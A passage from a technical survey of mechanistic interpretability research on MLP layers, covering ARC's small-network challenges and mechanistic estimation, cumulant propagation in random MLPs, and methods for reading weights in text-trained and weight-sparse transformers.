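But this follows from algebra alone. MLP(kᵢ) equals Bφ(kᵢ), where B is the output matrix, so the sum becomes B S S⁻¹ φ(x) = Bφ(x). The identity holds whenever S has an inverse, even if the layer has learned a rule and memorised nothing, so it doesn't show how training produced φ or stored the facts. The group's summary leaves how pretrained language models store facts to future work.

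A construction proves that a scheme works and gives a lower limit on how much a layer can store. The explanation of the constructed network reaches level 4, since its designers wrote the weights from that explanation. But the schemes above differ in almost every detail, and for several of them, the number of facts stored grows with network size at nearly the same rate as in trained networks. Matching that rate is therefore weak evidence that a trained network uses any particular scheme.

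Matching the exact number of facts that trained networks store would also not be enough. Within days of the challenge's publication, AI agents found hand-coded weights that store about as many facts, and sometimes slightly more. Trained networks can also store fewer facts than their architecture allows. In one version of the transformer, training failed above 504 facts, but the same architecture stored 672 with weights copied from a network trained without normalisation.

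One of the two researchers has since had the agents look for constructions whose weights and activations also resemble those of trained networks. Gromov's formula for modular addition passed a test of this kind when Swaroop replaced the trained neurons with ideal waves. Such a test is probably harder for random facts, because there is no reason to expect that a few numbers describe each neuron. The comparison may have to rely on statistics, such as the number of neurons active per fact and the distribution of the weights, and quite different constructions could have the same statistics.

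A more useful test would be to find facts in a network that someone else has trained, which the same researcher cares about more than adding or deleting facts. Dugan and colleagues can already change the facts in a one-layer transformer by replacing its whole MLP layer with a newly built one, but they can do this without knowing how the old layer stored them. Finding the facts would require a storage scheme that trained networks use, and it could help separate memorised data from general rules in a language model's weights.

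## Small ReLU networks that resist full explanation

*AlgZoo* (January 2026), from the Alignment Research Center, presents networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The rule for that task is short, whereas random facts may have no short description. The centre, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters, but it failed to fully explain one with 432 despite substantial effort.

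Size is not the main obstacle to explaining these networks. Yip and colleagues explained the neurons of a larger MLP layer, with about 131,000 weights, as an integral.

The three networks that the centre describes in detail are recurrent networks, not transformers. A recurrent network reads a list one number at a time and keeps a short vector, its hidden state, as memory. For each number x, it computes

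new state = ReLU(H · old state + v x),

where H is a matrix and v a vector. After the last number, another matrix turns the state into one logit for each position in the list. Like an MLP layer, each step multiplies by a matrix and applies ReLU, so reading ten numbers is similar to passing through ten layers that share their weights. These networks have no attention and no vocabulary, and each input is a single number. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from chains of ReLUs, which language models also have.

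### Accuracy without samples

For the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, one deduced from the weights rather than generalised from a sample of inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the programme, says that "mechanistic" has no clear definition but offers a rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The rule also applies to a network's parts, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, one may not assume that they are correlated in general.

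A mechanistic estimate can be poor. For example, without looking at the weights, one could estimate that a network choosing among ten positions has an accuracy of 10%. The centre therefore grades estimates in two ways.

The first compares the estimate's squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on a small network. Running the 432-parameter network once takes about 2,900 multiplications, and 1,000 random inputs are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. For trained networks, the estimator may need advice about how training produced the weights. A stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimate always does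 strictly better, is false. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model found. The original conjecture remains open.

The second way is surprise accounting, which measures how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained. A fact with a probability of 1/2 has one bit of surprise, and a fact with a probability of 1/2¹¹ has 11. Suppose a network answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as guessing 20 coin flips correctly, or 20 bits. If the signs of five weights imply all 20 answers, those signs contribute 5 bits and the answers add none, so the total falls to 5 bits.

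The centre calls a network fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. Nobody can measure that number directly, but it can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

### Ten parameters

The smallest of the three networks has two neurons and reads two numbers, x and then y. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network has to say which position holds it. After analysing the trained weights, the centre wrote a perfect version by hand:

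1. After reading x, the neurons hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x).
2. The first neuron then subtracts its old value, adds the other neuron's old value and adds y. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the result is ReLU(y − x). The second neuron does the reverse and gets ReLU(x − y).
3. The logit for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which is y − x. The logit for the second position is x − y.

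For 3 followed by 5, the logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes. The difference between its logits has the form a₀x − a₁y, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which neurons are on. These on-off patterns divide the input plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. In four wedges, only one neuron is on at the end, and the sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer.

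The other two wedges lie around the line x = y. Both neurons are active in these wedges, and the answer there is always right only if a₀ equals a₁. In the trained network, a₀ and a₁ agree to about 1 part in 2,048, so the network can fail only when x and y are almost equal.

The inputs follow a normal distribution in which every direction in the plane is equally likely, so the error rate is the fraction of a full turn between the line x = y and the network's actual boundary. At 45°, a difference of 1/2,048 in slope is an angle of about 1/4,096 radians. This gap occurs on both sides of the origin, so the total is about 1/2,048 out of 2π radians, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. The measured rate is very close to this. Estimating it as precisely by random sampling would have taken tens of thousands of inputs.

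The centre counts the surprise as follows:

| What it checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in H is larger than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four outer wedges | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to 1 part in 2,048 in both inner wedges | 22 |

The total is 40 bits, though 36 should be enough because the third row follows from the first two. The centre considers the total plausible for full understanding because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal to get such a low error rate. This explanation reaches level 4 on the four-level scale.

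Checking every wedge worked only because there are six. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so an explanation that checked them all would soon accumulate more bits of surprise than the weights contain, and would take longer than sampling.

### Thirty-two parameters, then 432

The next network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. A check of every region would already be too long to count as an explanation, so the centre used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat similar regions together. It produced two estimates that use different symmetries and amounts of computation. Both roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The centre is less sure that it fully understands this network, as measured by surprise, but the analysis led to a hand-written network with 99.99% accuracy.

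The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Processing a list involves 160 on-or-off neuron states, so the centre looked for meaningful features instead of listing regions, and found them in five neurons.

Before the network reads a number x, the values of neurons 2 and 4 sum to the largest number so far, M. When it reads x, neuron 2 becomes M and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − M), so their new sum is the larger of M and x. Neuron 7 becomes ReLU(M − x), which is how far x falls below M. Neuron 6 does the same with only neuron 2's old value, which is the maximum without the number just before x. Neuron 1 combines the old values of the other four neurons to leave out the number before that.

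For the list 2, 5, 1, the neurons take these values:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

In the last row, neuron 7 gives 5 − 1 = 4. Neuron 6 leaves out the 5 and gives 2 − 1 = 1. Neuron 1 leaves out the 2, so the maximum is still 5 and it also gives 4. These features are useful for the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the second-largest number then becomes the maximum.

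The centre extended the idea to a hand-written network that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. This network is right 99% of the time but needs 22 neurons, while the trained network has 16. The centre could not match most of the trained neurons to the hand-written ones. Its formulas for the first five trained neurons are only approximate, and the errors matter more in the more complex neurons. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections. The account therefore reaches level 3 for fewer than a third of the neurons and gives no useful estimate of the accuracy.

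### Attempts since January

The centre published the 432-parameter network as a challenge to find a method that matches sampling. One good estimate of the network's accuracy would not be enough to show that a method works, because a lucky guess of 95% would be off by only 0.3 points. Entrants can instead add enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy considerably, and average the method's squared error over many noisy copies.

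When Martin Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Deleting parts of the network usually did serious damage, so it seems to have few spare neurons. Keane also fixed which neurons are on at each step, which reduces the steps after the second large number to a single matrix for each pair of positions. This helps describe how the network works on simplified lists, but it doesn't yet provide an estimate of the network's accuracy on ordinary ones.

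None of the posts the Alignment Research Center has since listed on its site presents a solution. In June 2026, the centre's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described designing good estimators for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". By then the centre had turned to untrained networks.

### Random MLPs

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights over normally distributed inputs. They compute the estimate from the network's weights, without running it on any input.

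The average output of a network with one hidden layer is easy to compute exactly. Suppose a neuron's read vector is (3, 4) and its two inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its pre-activation is then normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of ReLU over such a distribution is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), which here is about 1.99. Multiplying each neuron's average by its write vector and adding the results gives the network's average output.

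Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer exactly normal or independent. Wu and colleagues describe the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the covariances. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations are from normal. The method, cumulant propagation, computes each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, up to a maximum order K.

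Matrix multiplication changes cumulants in a simple way, but ReLU requires an approximation. Take two normally distributed pre-activations with average 0, variance 1 and covariance c. After ReLU, their covariance is

0.25c + 0.080c² + smaller terms.

In a random network of width n, c is typically around 1/√n, or 1/16 for a width of 256. The first term alone is then only 2% too small. But the same formula with c = 1 gives a neuron's own variance, and the first term is then 27% too small at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such terms separately. When they left out this correction and a related one, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

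The paper proves that its best method takes time proportional to n/ε² to reach a squared error of ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, and a target error that shrinks quickly enough as the network gets wider. The guarantee holds on average over random weights, so it doesn't cover every individual network.

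Experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 agree with the theory when the networks are shallow. With two hidden layers, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four, roughly 10 to 100 times. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the current code is often slower than sampling.

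The method has a larger advantage over sampling when events are rare. In one test on networks with four hidden layers, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would almost always contain no such event.

Depth remains a problem even in untrained networks. The centre ran a public contest on random MLPs, which had 32 hidden layers of width 256 in the first main phase. According to *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, the advantage of the centre's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), from the contest's organisers, reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the next phase's networks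 wider and shallower so that cumulant methods could compete.

### Why training makes estimation harder

Wu and colleagues call trained MLPs "a key challenge". Their method works because high-order cumulants have little effect in wide random networks, but training can make particular cumulants important.

Averages and covariances can miss a connection among just three numbers. Let a and b each be 1 or −1 at random, and let c = ab. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero, but the product abc is always 1. If a later neuron is on only when abc = 1, it is always on. From averages and covariances alone, we would estimate that it is on half the time. Third-order cumulants would reveal the connection, but a similar connection among ten neurons would require tenth-order cumulants, and a layer of 256 neurons has about 3 × 10¹⁷ combinations of ten.

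An estimator for trained networks therefore needs information about which connections to track. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the plan for this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. At each training step, the estimator would receive updated advice about the structure that training had just added. The part that deals with training is still mostly a plan, and *A Mike's-Eye View* says the centre doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type" that it fully understands.

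### Whether an explanation has to match sampling

This standard arguably requires more than understanding. Someone who knew what all 16 neurons did in the 432-parameter network might still have no quick way to calculate how often they fail together. Sampling would do better, but only because running the network takes so little compute. The network's errors, which occur on 4.7% of lists, may also depend on irregularities that matter little to someone who wants to know how it finds the right answer.

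A method can also meet the standard without giving understanding in the ordinary sense. Cumulant propagation works on untrained networks, which have no learned algorithm to find. The centre accepts this, and says that its approach is ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not" interpretability. It is interested in rare failures of advanced AI systems, which sampling may never encounter, and for that purpose a good estimate matters more than a readable description.

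The standard is less strict than a compact proof in one respect, because an estimate may treat unexplained errors as typical instead of assuming the worst. The 432-parameter network counts as unexplained mainly because most of its neurons have no established description, so the account would be incomplete even for someone who didn't care about estimating accuracy. The objection that the standard is too strict is stronger for the 32-parameter network, where the remaining doubt is about how many bits of surprise a full understanding should leave.

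## Reading the weights of networks trained on text

AlgZoo's recurrent networks take plain numbers as input, so nobody has to work out what their inputs mean. A network trained on text packs thousands of features into a few hundred dimensions, so reading its virtual weights requires telling the useful ones from interference weights.

### Measuring interference in a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured both kinds in a transformer small enough to expand completely. They trained it on English text and code. It has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no layer normalisation or biases, so each direct route between two units is an exact product of matrices.

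The researchers replaced the MLP neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features because the neurons are polysemantic. They then multiplied out the matrices between every pair of units. An input is one of 4,096 tokens or one of 1,024 positions in the text, so there are 5,120 possible inputs.

| Virtual weights | Number |
|---|---|
| From pairs of inputs to attention scores, in four heads | 105 million |
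| From inputs through a head to logits | 84 million |
| From inputs through a head to features | 84 million |
| From inputs directly to logits | 21 million |
| From inputs directly to features | 21 million |
| From features to logits | 17 million |

The total is 331 million parameters, more than a hundred times the original transformer's 2.9 million. The expanded model gives the same outputs as the original when the transcoder's error is added back at each position. But the weights into and out of its features belong to the transcoder, not to the MLP layer's neurons.

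Turner and colleagues scored these weights in two ways. The effectiveness of a weight estimates how much the network's output probabilities change when the weight is removed. For a weight w into the logit of token j,

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where s is the activation of the unit the weight comes from and pⱼ is the probability of token j. For example, suppose s is 1. A weight of 2 into a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0002. A weight of 1 into a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, about 500 times as much. So a large weight can be ineffective if its target is never a plausible next token.

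Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. For a weight into a logit, the change in loss at one position is

ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if j is the right token.

The clearest example of interference involves the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which comes from a title in capitals in the training text. After "IN", the network correctly predicts the final "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the sw term is always missing for this weight. The logarithm is negative for any positive w, so removing the weight can only lower the loss. The connection presumably exists because 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions.

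The weight does little damage in practice, because other routes keep the probability of "utions" low. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, the top two targets, "T" and "E", were both sensible.

A feature's largest weights sometimes reflect what it responds to, but they can also mislead. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise pieces of Chinese characters. Another responds to the ends of French and other European words, but its largest weights involve Arabic tokens. A third is active on newlines in code. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, but position inputs that arrive through attention nearly cancel their effect. The weight from the newline token ranks far lower. The weights that matter are strongly negative ones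 from other whitespace tokens, which stop the feature from responding at those tokens when attention sends it a similar signal.

### How many weights are useful

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole expanded model, starting with the least effective. The original model's loss on the test text was 3.38 nats.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
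| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. But removing 85% of the weights still leaves 50 million, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. Cutting the model to 1% of its virtual weights, roughly the original number of parameters, made it perform much worse.

A better score probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Excluding those whose true effect might be zero still left tens of percent, or tens of millions of weights in the full model. But an estimated 2.4% of the weights (8 million) provide 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% (45 million) provide 99%. These totals add up effects measured one weight at a time, so a model with only those weights could do worse than they suggest.

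Turner and colleagues blame the choice of units. For instance, it takes 10,000 virtual weights between individual tokens to express the rule that any of 100 word-ending tokens can come before any of 100 word-starting tokens. With one feature for each group, it would take about 200.

In this small model, the virtual weights describe how the units compute together, because a transcoder feature only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. But the description is longer than the network, and it does not explain the original neurons.

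### Splitting the matrices into parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for better units in the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part reads the activations along one direction v and writes along another direction u. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. A remainder term, which training keeps small, makes the parts sum exactly to the matrix.

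Infinitely many sums of this kind exist, so the method trains the parts to meet further conditions. A second network gives each part a score from 0 to 1 for each token, predicting how necessary the part is, and training pushes these scores down. Any part with a score of 0 must be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination with other unnecessary parts. Testing every combination would take too long, so Bushnaq and colleagues test random ones and use an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging combination.

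Suppose two parts add 5 and −5 to the same logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one shifts it by 5. A test that removed all the supposedly unnecessary parts at once would miss this. The stricter condition also makes the method less likely to represent one general mechanism as many narrow parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to four times as many parts, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas the number of features in transcoders kept rising with transcoder size.

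In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method found about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. Many have a recognisable role, such as a part of an attention matrix that responds to forms of the verb "to be". Changing the output of a single part was enough to change which emoticons the model predicts.

The web version of the paper reports how well the parts reproduce the model.

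| What runs | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Unnecessary parts removed by random amounts | 2.84 |
| Only parts with a score above 0 | 2.94 |

The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. At equal sparsity, the parts damaged the model less than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective.

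The adversary also found sets of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal destroys the output. The output distribution differed from the original by 0.83 nats after 20 steps of search and by 40 nats after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to survive an unlimited search, but they expect theirs could be much more robust.

### What happens between the parts

Parts of this kind don't explain an MLP layer by themselves, because the nonlinear function comes between its two matrices. In the two-neuron example from the start of this report, both neurons read a + b, so the input matrix is already a single part, and the output matrix, with weights 1 and −2, is another. We could know both parts and still not know that the output is 1 for a sum of 1 and 0 for a sum of 2, because that also depends on the bias and the ReLUs.

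Bushnaq and colleagues note in an appendix that their method measures how strongly one part influences another on a given text, but does not identify the function that connects them. In the worst case, each neuron would combine all the parts of the input matrix in its own complicated way.

They give a reason to expect a simpler structure, in which parts of a layer interact only in small groups. A single layer might contain one circuit that looks up the Eiffel Tower's city and another that uses modular addition to calculate months. If these circuits interacted, they would corrupt each other's answers, so training should keep them apart.

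To check this, they estimated how much part c′ interferes with part c in the input matrix. The estimate multiplies two ratios:

I(c, c′) = (Σᵢ |uᵢ| |u′ᵢ| / Σᵢ uᵢ²) × (Σₜ |zₜ| |z′ₜ| / Σₜ zₜ²)

Here uᵢ and u′ᵢ are the weights from the two parts to neuron i, and zₜ and z′ₜ are their activations at token t, multiplied by their necessity scores. The interaction is 0 if the parts feed different neurons or are never necessary at the same token. A part's interaction with itself is always 1.

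In the first layer, most values were far below 1. The large ones mostly involved parts with related functions, or a few parts that interact with nearly everything. The second layer had many more large values, perhaps because the decomposition had gone wrong there. The measure is crude and doesn't show whether an interaction affects the output. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they "cannot provide a real answer" yet to whether the parts will make the nonlinear computation readable. The method therefore describes parts of the matrices and some of the interactions between them, which is level 2 for an MLP layer.

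### Individual neurons in ordinary models

Transcoders and parameter decomposition both rest on the assumption that neurons are poor units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output vector, which have no special meaning. Arora and colleagues used the activations just before the output matrix, each of which belongs to one neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, this change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

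The rest of the improvement came from a different way of choosing neurons. For each input, the method runs the model and then treats every nonlinear step as a fixed multiplication. For example, SiLU(z) is z multiplied by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so the method holds 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) at its value for that input. The model's output then changes linearly with each neuron, and a neuron's score is its activation times the slope.

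Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". When they held all but about 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons in the model's MLP layers at their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Holding only those 200 at their averages removed nearly all of that preference. These circuits of neurons were about as small as the best ones made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features.

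In a harder example, the model must name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method found 257 neurons with high scores, and Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states. One neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. But the "state" group had no effect on the top answer, and they assigned no role to most of the 257 neurons.

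This method describes influence for particular inputs. In the two-neuron example, it would give an influence of 1 when b is off and −1 when b is on, without explaining why the sign changes. Holding the nonlinear steps fixed makes the circuits easy to trace, but it also removes the part of the MLP layer that most needs explaining. The number of connections is also a problem, because keeping over 80% of the model's performance took tens of thousands of them, about a tenth of those possible among 1,000 neurons.

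### Reading a neuron's weights as words

Arora and colleagues used neuron descriptions that an automated system generated from the texts on which each neuron is active. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) starts from the weights instead. Multiplying a neuron's write vector by the unembedding matrix gives one score per token. A neuron with a single clear role has extreme scores for a few related tokens and small scores for the rest.

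They measure this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the scores after rescaling them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Normally distributed scores have a kurtosis of 3. If 10 tokens out of 10,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 1,000. Neurons that other researchers had already linked to single concepts had unusually high kurtosis.

Most neurons have mixed scores, so Avrahamy and colleagues search for simpler directions close to each weight vector. An optimiser rotates the vector to raise its kurtosis, while a penalty keeps it close to the original. They then hide the tokens that stood out and search again, 50 times per vector. They call the resulting directions vocabulary channels. The search needs the model's weights but no text.

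To test whether the channels matter, they removed individual channels from a neuron's weights. The neuron's activation fell to near zero on texts that matched the removed channel and hardly changed on other texts. When the model put a write vector into words, removing a channel from that vector cut the frequency of the channel's tokens by 87–90%.

The channels' descriptions are less reliable. In one test, a language model was given a text that activated a neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five options. It was right 49–60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 36–49% for features from sparse autoencoders. The descriptions were based on both the weights and texts that activate the neuron, so the result isn't evidence that the weights alone are enough to describe a channel.

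Channels divide one neuron's vectors into more readable pieces, but they don't explain how a neuron in a gated layer combines its two readings, or how thousands of neurons produce an answer together. Interpreting the vectors as words also works best in the middle and later layers, where the residual stream is closer to the form the model uses to output tokens.

### Training with mostly zero weights

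One can also train a network to have few weights to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily spread one concept over many dimensions.

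The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other unit held at its average. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model that predicted Python code about equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has two MLP neurons and uses only nine connections. The neurons and attention channels in it have 41 connections in total, so a reader could plausibly find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. But the two neurons mainly respond to the token at their own position, so they rarely combine two inputs, which is where ReLUs became hard to read in earlier sections. The example shows that single neurons can be readable, but it doesn't test whether we could read a layer that adds numbers.

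In the forum post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls sparse weights a very direct way to rule out interference. However, the models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers doubt that the approach will ever produce a frontier model. Larger models gave a better balance between performance and readability, but nobody has yet kept them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with linear maps between the two, to try to explain the ordinary models, but those results are preliminary.

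### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's "true computations". This could happen because the search favors circuits that do the task with few units, whether or not they do it in the same way as the full model. For example, two routes might contribute to an answer in the full model, while the search keeps only the shorter one.

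The objection doesn't apply equally to every circuit. One circuit in the original work closes nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that longer lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did make these mistakes, so at least this circuit captures something the model really does. (It relies on attention and not on an MLP layer.)

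Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual MLP weights without choosing a task. They set a single nonzero weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

To test a rule, they set the weight to zero on every token except those where the rule holds. A rule is good if this undoes at least 75% of the damage caused by zeroing the weight on every token, if keeping the weight only where the rule fails undoes at most 25%, and if the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens. The table shows the share of weights with a good rule, first on one new sample of text and then under a stricter test on ten.

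| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and ordinary models is convincing, and it remained when other language models wrote the rules. The percentages are less certain, since they changed by up to 30 points with the choice of language model. The abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which is higher than the stricter test supports.

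One neuron in OpenAI's sparse model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Separate rules described when these weights matter, such as for one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers, which gives more detail than the label "detects digits". But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that such rules describe when a weight is active and not what it computes.

### Replacing the nonlinear function with a product

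All of these methods either leave the nonlinear function unexplained or replace it with something else. A bilinear layer removes it from the architecture. Each neuron has two read vectors, g and u, as in the gated layers of Llama, but it simply multiplies the two readings:

MLP(x) = (g₁ · x)(u₁ · x) w₁ + (g₂ · x)(u₂ · x) w₂ + …

The layer can still compute things that a linear layer can't. In the two-neuron example, the output has to be 1 exactly when a and b differ. A single bilinear neuron whose read vectors are both (1, −1) does this, because

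(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab,

and a² = a when a is 0 or 1. We can read the answer from the coefficients: each input adds 1 by itself, and the pair subtracts 2. Unlike the path products at the start of this report, these numbers are correct for every input.

The same works for a layer of any width. Choose an output direction d, such as the one that raises a particular logit. The layer's output in that direction is

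d · MLP(x) = Σᵢ (d · wᵢ)(gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x) = xᵀQx,

where Q is a symmetric matrix that we can calculate from the weights alone. Each entry off the diagonal is half the effect of one pair of inputs occurring together. We can then rewrite Q using its eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, which are perpendicular directions of length 1:

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

In the example, Q has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 2, with the direction (1, −1)/√2, so the whole computation depends only on the square of the input's component along that direction. If only a few eigenvalues are large in a trained layer, a few directions account for almost all of the effect that hundreds of neurons have on that output. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues used this decomposition in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), and Avrahamy and colleagues summarise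 its result as showing that the weights can break down into interpretable components.

This is the only method here that describes exactly how a layer's inputs combine without using a substitute network or a fixed set of texts. However, it requires a model built with bilinear layers, which GPT-2 and Llama don't have. Llama's gated neurons are close to bilinear, since the z/2 term in SiLU(z) gives a bilinear product, but SiLU(z) also has a second term that isn't bilinear.

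The exact description also covers only one layer at a time. A second bilinear layer multiplies quantities that are already products, so its output depends on combinations of up to four of the original inputs. Superposition also remains after the nonlinear function is removed. If 4,096 features share the residual stream, each output direction has about 8.4 million pairs of input features (counting each feature with itself). Many of these pairs will have nonzero effects only because the features overlap, so we would still need to separate useful weights from interference.
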